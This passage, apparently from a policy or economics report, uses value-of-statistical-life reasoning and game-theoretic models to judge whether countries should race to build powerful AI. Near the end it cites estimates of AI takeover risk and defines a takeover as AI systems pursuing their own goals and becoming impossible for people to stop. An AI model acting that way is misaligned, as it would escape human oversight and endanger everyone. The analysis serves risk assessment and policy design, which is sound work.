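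Weitzman (2009), in *On modeling and interpreting the economics of catastrophic climate change*, raised a more basic problem, known as the dismal theorem. If nobody can put a convincing upper limit on the damage, the expected loss may be infinite. For example, if there is a 1-in-2 chance of losing one unit, a 1-in-4 chance of losing two, a 1-in-8 chance of losing four, and so on without end, each possibility adds half a unit to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. The expected loss can also be infinite with the utility function −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption, c, approaches zero. Society would then give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin.

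Using the value of a statistical life keeps the expected loss finite when the worst outcome is the death of everyone now alive. On the scale used here, each person who dies loses only 6 units a year, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is a billionth as bad as certain extinction. The expected loss can become infinite only if the analyst allows for an unlimited number of future people or for fates much worse than death.

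The surviving part of Weitzman's argument concerns the probability. In an earlier version, *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, he traced the problem to the difficulty of learning about extreme outcomes. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction from AI is equally likely to be 0.01, 1 or 20 percent. The average is 7 percent, and 95 percent of it comes from the highest estimate. Using the middle estimate would understate the expected loss by a factor of seven. Research that confirmed or ruled out the 20 percent estimate would therefore be very valuable.

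### What governments have paid to avoid extinction

Economists can also look at how governments treat a danger that really could kill everyone. Chevalier does this for asteroids. NASA created an office for planetary defense and, in a 2022 test called DART, deflected a harmless asteroid large enough to destroy a city. She works out what this spending implies about the value of an American life:

1. Without protection, the yearly chance that an asteroid destroys the United States or a large part of it is about 2.4 in a million.
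2. She guesses that the program has halved this. Over ten years, it removes a risk of 12 in a million.
3. Across 340 million Americans, that prevents about 4,080 deaths on average.
4. The program has cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate. That is roughly $0.75 million per life.

The comparable figure in Jones's calculation is $7.5 million, ten times as much. Europe, which has paid for a follow-up mission, spends about half as much per person as the United States. Its VSL is also about half as high, so its spending falls short by a similar factor. Other countries spend almost nothing.

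Chevalier offers several explanations. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Or they may care a great deal but find very low probabilities hard to judge, and so put little pressure on politicians. Governments may also be waiting for others to pay. Public indifference doesn't seem to be the reason. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of Americans called asteroid defense a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought the agency shouldn't do it. But the survey didn't ask how much people would pay, so it can't show whether they consider extinction as bad as the sum of the deaths.

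The $0.75 million figure is also very rough. About two-fifths of the risk in the first step comes from smaller asteroids that would destroy a city, but the calculation counts them as killing every American. Counting only asteroids that could end civilization raises the figure to about $1.2 million. Including the benefits beyond the first ten years would lower it again.

A more serious difficulty is that a program's price doesn't reveal the most its buyers would have paid. Buying a $20 smoke detector doesn't show that a person values their life at very little. The calculation works only if NASA could have bought more safety at the same price and chose not to. Chevalier states this assumption and accepts that the next billion dollars might have bought less safety, in which case the decision implied a higher value of life. She still thinks that spending is probably low by the standard of the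 VSL, and the evidence supports her. But the evidence doesn't show that the VSL is the wrong standard, because voters and officials may be making a mistake.

### Whether knowing about the danger weakens the response

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, suggest another reason for low spending. A higher risk of extinction makes everyone less likely to be around to enjoy the future, so people who learn of the danger can be expected to become more impatient and invest less, including in their own safety.

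Their model separates a person's ordinary risk of death from the risk that everyone dies. To someone who cares only about themselves, a 1 percent yearly risk is equally bad from either source. Someone who cares about their descendants can hedge against their own death by having children, who will enjoy whatever the parent has saved. Nobody can hedge against extinction this way, because it kills the children too. If each generation exactly replaces itself and parents value their descendants' consumption as much as their own, the risk of extinction still makes the family impatient, but ordinary deaths no longer do.

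Suppose such a family considers an investment that will pay off in 30 years. If the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, there is a 97 percent chance that anyone will be alive to benefit. If the risk is 1 percent, the chance falls to 74 percent, which makes the same seawall or new university worth about a quarter less to them.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for measures that reduce the risk itself, if people believe they will work. Whether a higher risk makes such a measure more attractive depends on how impatient people are for reasons other than the risk. In their model there are no such reasons, so the same proportional cut is worth less when the risk is higher, as in the paradox. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, humanity can expect 1,000 more years, and cutting the risk by a tenth adds 111 years. At 1 percent, it can expect 100 years, and the same proportional cut adds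 11.

Ordinary discounting reverses this. If people also discount the future by 3 percent a year, cutting a 0.1 percent risk by a tenth adds the equivalent of about 0.1 years, and cutting a 1 percent risk by a tenth adds about 0.6, so the same measure is about six times as valuable at the higher risk. In Jones's model, optimal spending also rises with the risk, and *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the same pair of economists, concludes that people should rationally spend massive sums on AI safety. The paradox therefore better explains why people neglect projects with distant payoffs than why they neglect measures that would lower the risk within a few years. Someone who hears only that AI may kill everyone has a reason to save less, but if they also hear of a measure that would probably help, they have a reason to pay for it.

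## Judging a decision to race

In Jones's models, one decision-maker sets the risk for everyone. A country with a rival has less control over that risk. If it slows down, the rival may carry on and reach powerful AI first, so the country must weigh the risk it adds by racing against what it could lose by holding back. Racing here means developing AI faster, and at higher risk, than the country would without a rival.

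### The comparison for one citizen

Take a citizen who cares only about their own survival and consumption. If their country races, it wins with probability q. The citizen gets the winner's consumption if it wins and the loser's if it loses. If both countries hold back, the citizen gets an agreed level of consumption for certain and faces a lower risk of death.

1. Write r for the risk of death if the country races. Expected utility is (1 − r) · [q · u(win) + (1 − q) · u(lose)].
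2. Write s for the risk of death under restraint. Expected utility is (1 − s) · u(agreed).
3. Racing is better if (1 − r) · [q · u(win) + (1 − q) · u(lose)] > (1 − s) · u(agreed).
4. Solving for the extra risk gives r − s < (1 − s) · [1 − u(agreed) / (q · u(win) + (1 − q) · u(lose))].

When the right-hand side is negative, the citizen should refuse to race even if racing adds no risk. The examples below set s to zero, which changes little as long as restraint is fairly safe.

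With a gamma of 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Suppose racing would certainly make the citizen ten times richer, which gives 6.9 units of utility a year, and an agreement would make them five times richer, which gives 6.8. Racing is then justified only if it adds at most 1 − 6.8/6.9, or 1.4 percentage points, of risk. Jones's cutoff for adopting AI at all was 4.9 percent with the same gamma. The cutoff for racing is lower because the agreement already provides most of the benefit.

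No country can be certain of winning. If racing gives an even chance of tenfold consumption or today's level, the citizen's average utility is 6.45. That is lower than the utility of a guaranteed fivefold rise, even if racing is perfectly safe, although the gamble has the higher average consumption (5.5 times today's). The chance of winning would have to exceed 89 percent to justify any added risk.

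Racing looks better if restraint means staying at today's level while a rival wins. Racing then averages 6.45 units and restraint gives 6, so an even chance of winning justifies a risk of catastrophe of up to 7 percent. If losing also halves consumption, the loser gets 5 units and the average from racing falls to 5.95. A country that would otherwise lose for certain could then accept a risk of up to 16 percent. A country that could get an agreement to stay at today's level should take it, even if racing carried no risk of catastrophe, because 6 units is more than 5.95.

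The table repeats these cases with a gamma of 1, where utility is 6 + log c, and with a gamma of 0.5, which fits the lower measured income elasticities of the VSL.

| Outcome of racing | Outcome of restraint | Most extra risk, gamma 2 | Gamma 1 | Gamma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's consumption for certain | Five times | 1.4% | 8.3% | 18% |
| Even chance of ten times or today's level | Five times | none | none | none |
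| Even chance of ten times or today's level | Today's level | 7.0% | 16% | 26% |
| Even chance of ten times or half | Today's level | none | 12% | 24% |
| Even chance of ten times or half | Half | 16% | 22% | 31% |

The result in the second row is the firmest because it holds for every gamma in the table. The other rows' results depend on what the country would get by holding back.

These figures leave out the lives that AI might save by arriving sooner, but that benefit is small compared with the differences between the rows. Even if AI halved mortality, a year's delay would be only as bad as adding about 0.65 points of risk, with a gamma of 2.

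### The case for racing

Supporters of racing doubt that anyone will offer the guaranteed fivefold rise. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe an argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. In October 2025, prominent scientists called for a ban on building superintelligence until it was safe. Shortly afterward, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that the United States would give China an enormous advantage by stopping alone.

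Holding back also removes less risk when the rival races anyway. If a rival racing alone creates a 10 percent risk of extinction and two racers create 11 percent, the second country lowers the risk by only one percentage point by staying out.

Losing could also do far more harm than reducing income. A rival with much stronger AI might dominate the losing country militarily and end its self-government. The VSL can't measure that loss, because wage studies compare money with death, not freedom with death. But the utility scale can show how much the loss would affect the decision. Suppose life under a dominant rival is worth 3 units a year, half as much as life today. If restraint means certain defeat, an even chance of winning justifies a 39 percent risk with a gamma of 2, and a 47 percent risk with a gamma of 1. If defeat is as bad as death, the same chance of winning justifies any risk short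 of certainty.

This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but the worse defeat is, the more a country should want an agreement that its rival will keep. With a gamma of 2, the even race is now worth 4.95 units, and an agreement to stay at today's level is worth 6.

A country can therefore ask how likely its rival must be to match its restraint for restraint to be the better choice. Suppose any race carries a 10 percent risk of extinction and matched restraint carries none.

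1. Racing gives 0.9 × 4.95 = 4.46 units.
2. Restraint gives 6 units if the rival matches it, and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 if it doesn't.
3. Restraint is better if the chance of a match is above 53 percent.

If the agreement allowed consumption to rise fivefold, 43 percent would be enough. With a gamma of 1, the two figures are 72 and 49 percent. A country that could switch to racing once it caught its rival cheating would need less trust, because it wouldn't be certain to lose.

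Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, adds that speed may not secure a lead. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which could take six to 12 months. If the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. In the inequality, progress that a rival can steal raises r without raising q. Christiano admits that few people share his view, but it answers the argument for racing while accepting its assumption of a hostile rival.

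### Whose losses the racer counts

Everyone bears the risk of extinction, but whoever decides to race may count only some of those people. At a VSL of $10 million, a 0.1 percent risk of extinction costs Americans $10,000 each, or $3.4 trillion in all, which is about 11 percent of a year's GDP. The cost to the world is at least $13.6 trillion.

Suppose racing would add this 0.1 percent and bring Americans $5 trillion in benefits. If the government counts only its own citizens, the net gain is $1.6 trillion. If it counts everyone, there is a net loss of at least $8.6 trillion, unless foreigners also benefit. If the rival responds by racing too and adds another 0.1 percent, the cost to Americans doubles to $6.8 trillion, and much of the $5 trillion may disappear because neither side gets ahead.

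A company counts even fewer people. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has a million American shareholders. A 0.1 percent risk of extinction costs them $1 billion in expected share value and $10 billion for their own lives. A project that earned them $12 billion would therefore pass their cost-benefit test, although the risk costs Americans about 300 times as much as it costs the shareholders. A company can also be too cautious if it counts only its shareholders, because it ignores most of what its customers would gain.

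Very rich founders should be more careful than this if gamma is 2. Someone who consumes 100 times the American average already has 6.99 of a possible 7 units, so unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only 0.14 percent. If gamma is 1, doubling their consumption would justify a risk of about 6 percent. If gamma is 2, founders who race must think the risk is tiny, want something other than consumption, or believe that others would take the risk anyway.

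Anthropic's case resembles the last of these. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing for the company's share sale warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself.

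Chevalier also warns that if the United States accepts costly limits on AI, countries that gain more from an immediate rise in income may respond by taking more risk. On the utility scale with a gamma of 2, a poorer person should accept a higher risk for the same growth, so poorer countries have a reason to respond this way. An agreement would therefore have to offer them enough of AI's benefits to make restraint worthwhile.

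### Three models of the race

Researchers have also modeled the race as a game between two countries. Their results depend on how much they assume winning is worth and how bad they assume ruin would be, and the VSL can be used to check both assumptions.

A model from June 2025 concerns an agreement that countries would verify with tamper-resistant hardware in AI chips. In Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a country can keep the agreement or secretly break it and start a race. Keeping it has a utility of 1. Defeat and catastrophe both have a utility of 0. Breaking it pays if

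value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning > 1

The paper assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that a race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. The agreement is then stable unless the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would keep that chance well below 74 percent.

The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise, not a measurement. They reason that a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put winning at 2 to 10, while a state content with its position would put it near 1. This scale and the VSL scale both set death at zero, so they are comparable. With a gamma of 2, even unlimited wealth is worth only 7/6, or 1.17 times, today's utility. Replacing 1.5 with 1.17 raises the 74 percent to 95 percent and makes the agreement much more stable.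 With a gamma of 1, winning could be worth 1.5, but only if the winners consumed 20 times as much as today.

Setting defeat at zero has the opposite effect, because it makes a failed gamble look as bad as death. With a gamma of 2, a person whose consumption halves still has five-sixths of today's utility. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this can make cheating more tempting. With both changes, the threshold is 83 percent, which is still higher than the original.

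The agreement is less secure with a gamma of 1. If the winner gets ten times today's consumption and the loser gets half, a 45 percent chance of winning is enough to justify cheating on an agreement that keeps people at today's level. But if the agreement makes people five times richer, even certainty of winning would not justify a 10 percent risk with either gamma. Sharing the gains from AI could therefore stabilize the agreement as much as better inspections would.

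The paper also understates its case through an error. It puts the risk above which cheating is never worthwhile at 1 divided by the value of winning, or 67 percent when that value is 1.5. By its own inequality, the correct figure is 1 − 1/1.5, or 33 percent. The paper also acknowledges a limitation that weakens its case. A country almost certain to win could use part of its lead to make its AI safer, so a high risk might not deter it.

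#### When the cost of ruin cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first circulated in December 2025, presents a second model with a much bleaker result. Two countries decide when to deploy a powerful AI, which is safe with probability π. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AI is safe, gets its whole value V. The second gets almost nothing. If the AI is unsafe, both suffer a loss D.

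1. The first country's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I.
2. The second country's is −(1 − π)D.
3. Going first is better if πV > I. The loss from ruin appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out.

Each country therefore deploys whenever the prize covers its own costs, no matter how bad a failure would be. Tan uses "suicide region" for the cases where a country deploys even though its own expected payoff is negative.

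The paper never gives D a number, but it can be estimated from the VSL. Suppose that deploying costs $1 trillion, the risk of extinction is 1 percent, and the lives in each country are worth $3.4 quadrillion, the total for the American population. Each country would deploy an AI worth just over $1 trillion, but given the risk to its own citizens, it should wait until the AI was worth $35 trillion. A planner who cared about both countries would wait until it was worth $70 trillion.

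Tan proposes two remedies. One is to promise the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be 49 percent in this example. The other is to make a country post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys an AI without a safety certificate. Full deterrence would require collateral of twice D, or $6.8 quadrillion here. Tan accepts that nobody could post that much but argues that smaller amounts would still help.

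The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one country waits, the other deploys at the same moment with the same chance of failure. If one country's restraint instead lowered the eventual risk by 0.1 percentage points, that reduction would be worth $3.4 trillion to its citizens. The country should then let its rival go first unless the AI was worth more than about $4.4 trillion. Tan also assumes that countries are risk-neutral, so that the hundredth trillion dollars is worth as much to them as the first. Evidence on the VSL suggests diminishing returns, which would make a very large prize a weaker reason to race.

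The same sensitivity can make the race worse. If a country believes its AI would be 0.1 points safer than its rival's, it would count going first as a $3.4 trillion gain in safety. That exceeds the $1 trillion cost, so it would deploy even an AI that earned nothing. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". Two rivals can both believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Nobody today can measure a difference as small as 0.1 points, so this may be a more serious problem than the cancellation.

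*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) applies the same payoffs to any number of players. The loss from ruin still does not affect the decision to go first. According to the paper, cooperation between developers can also speed up their work, which raises the expected damage unless they pay a fee that reflects that damage.

#### When fear of ruin leads to a pause

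In a May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues, the risk of a bad enough catastrophe can lead countries to stop racing. Each country either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and in the winner-take-all version a safe defeat is worth 0. Catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be larger than 1.

Racing also makes a country faster. In the version with little technological uncertainty, a country that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time. With that figure, the paper's formulas imply that each country will pause as long as the other does if C is above 1.6. If C is above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races. Between these two values, a shared pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on trust between the countries.

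The VSL scale gives a value for C, which is the utility a loser would forfeit by dying, divided by the gap in utility between winning and losing. The table assumes that the winner gets ten times today's consumption.

| Situation of the loser | C with gamma 2 | C with gamma 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's consumption | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| Half of today's consumption | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| A life half as good as today's | 0.8 | 0.6 |

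In the first two rows, equal countries would keep a shared pause but not pause alone. In the last row, they fear defeat enough to race. With a gamma of 2, they switch to racing when the loser's life falls to about 70 percent of today's value. In this model, ordinary economic losses would therefore still allow an agreement, but political domination might not.

An agreement to pause is harder to reach when one country has a lead. If one country would win an equal contest 73 percent of the time, it will join a pause if C is above 0.4, but the country behind will join only if C is above 2.8. On the VSL scale, the country behind would then accept a pause only in the top row of the table with a gamma of 2.

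The thresholds also depend on the model's parameter for technological uncertainty, which nobody has measured. The higher it is, the less an advantage in speed decides who wins. Doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. With a gamma of 2, both of the first two rows would then justify a unilateral pause. The model can therefore show only that a pause may be in a country's interest.

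The 15 percent risk is also a judgment. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys with probability estimates of about 5 percent for extinction and higher for a wider set of disasters. Lowering it to 5 percent changes the thresholds to 2.9 for a shared pause and 5.2 for a lone pause. The threshold for a lone pause falls because the model ties speed to risk, so a safer race also gives the racer a smaller head start.

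In this model, a pause only delays the point at which one country wins and the other loses. An agreement to share the gains would be worth more than a pause to anyone with diminishing marginal utility, so in this respect the model understates what countries could gain from a deal.

Roussel and Tan disagree about deterrence because they disagree about whether restraint reduces the risk. A shared pause removes the risk in Roussel's model, whereas in Tan's the risk is the same whichever country deploys. Tan discusses an earlier RAND model in which a high enough cost of ruin can also make cooperation stable, but says it describes countries deciding whether to start a race. Once a race is under way, he argues, each side has to assume that the other will keep accelerating. His argument fits countries that can't observe each other, but it fits less well as they become better able to verify a pause.

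### Comparing the cutoffs with current estimates

Most published estimates give the total risk from AI, but the cutoffs for racing apply only to the risk that racing adds. If the risk is 5 percent with a race and 4 percent without one, racing adds 1 percentage point, which is below the 1.4-point cutoff for choosing a guaranteed tenfold rise over a fivefold one. If the risk without a race is instead 2 percent, racing adds 3 points, which exceeds the cutoff.

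The 5 and 10 percent that Jones cites come from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Only one of the survey's four questions about extinction or similar outcomes produced the 10 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a focus on such scenarios distracts from harms AI already causes, but that is an argument about priorities and doesn't show that the figure is too high. A better reason for caution is that expertise in building AI may not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

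In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong records gave lower figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity. Christiano's estimates are much higher. In *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year is "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports the estimate he gave for the next three years at a lecture in Toronto.

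| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similar outcome | 5%, or 10% on one wording |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Subject experts in the same tournament | The same | 12% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within a year | about 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover within three years at full speed | about 50% |

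The estimates cover different events, as well as differing in size. Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and becoming impossible for people to stop. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he doesn't equate a takeover with extinction. Most catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity would also leave survivors.

The survey's 5 percent averages over futures with and without a race. Aarne and Petrie reason that the risk in an unrestricted race must be higher, and they use 10 percent. For the average still to be 5 percent, the surveyed researchers would have to think the world at least as likely to avoid such a race as to have one. That seems optimistic, though Aarne and Petrie also count wars and other disasters that the survey left out. If 10 percent is right, and restraint would lower the risk to between zero and 5 percent, racing adds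 5 to 10 points. With a gamma of 2, that range is well above 1.4 points, and it includes the 7 percent for a country that would otherwise stay at today's level.

Christiano comes closer to separating the two risks. He estimates the risk at 10 percent for the next year, but "significantly more" if developers go at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. His estimate of 50 percent over three years also assumes the fastest possible development. He hopes governments will intervene, but says the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then. He gives no figure for that case, so how much of the risk comes from speed is unknown.

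The reduction in risk wouldn't have to be large to justify slowing down. Suppose a takeover is as bad as extinction, and a country can either take an even chance of tenfold consumption or stay at today's level. With a gamma of 2, slowing down is better if it lowers the risk from 50 percent to 46 percent. With a gamma of 1, it would have to lower the risk to 40 percent. If a takeover is only half as bad as extinction and gamma is 2, the 46 percent threshold becomes 39 percent.

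*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* collects forecasts from a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and many of the forecasts are conditional on specific scenarios for AI progress. These are more useful for a decision about racing than a single estimate of total risk. But a country needs to know how much its own restraint would change the risk, and faster progress isn't always the result of a race.

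That change is likely to be largest when a rival also holds back, and the cutoffs are lowest then too. If the rival won't stop, restraint removes less risk and gives up more, and the cutoffs rise to 7 or 16 percent with a gamma of 2. Two people who agree that the total risk is 10 percent can therefore reach opposite conclusions if only one of them expects the rival to hold back too. When the alternative is a guaranteed fivefold rise, an even race is a bad choice on every estimate in the table, including the superforecasters' 2.1 percent.
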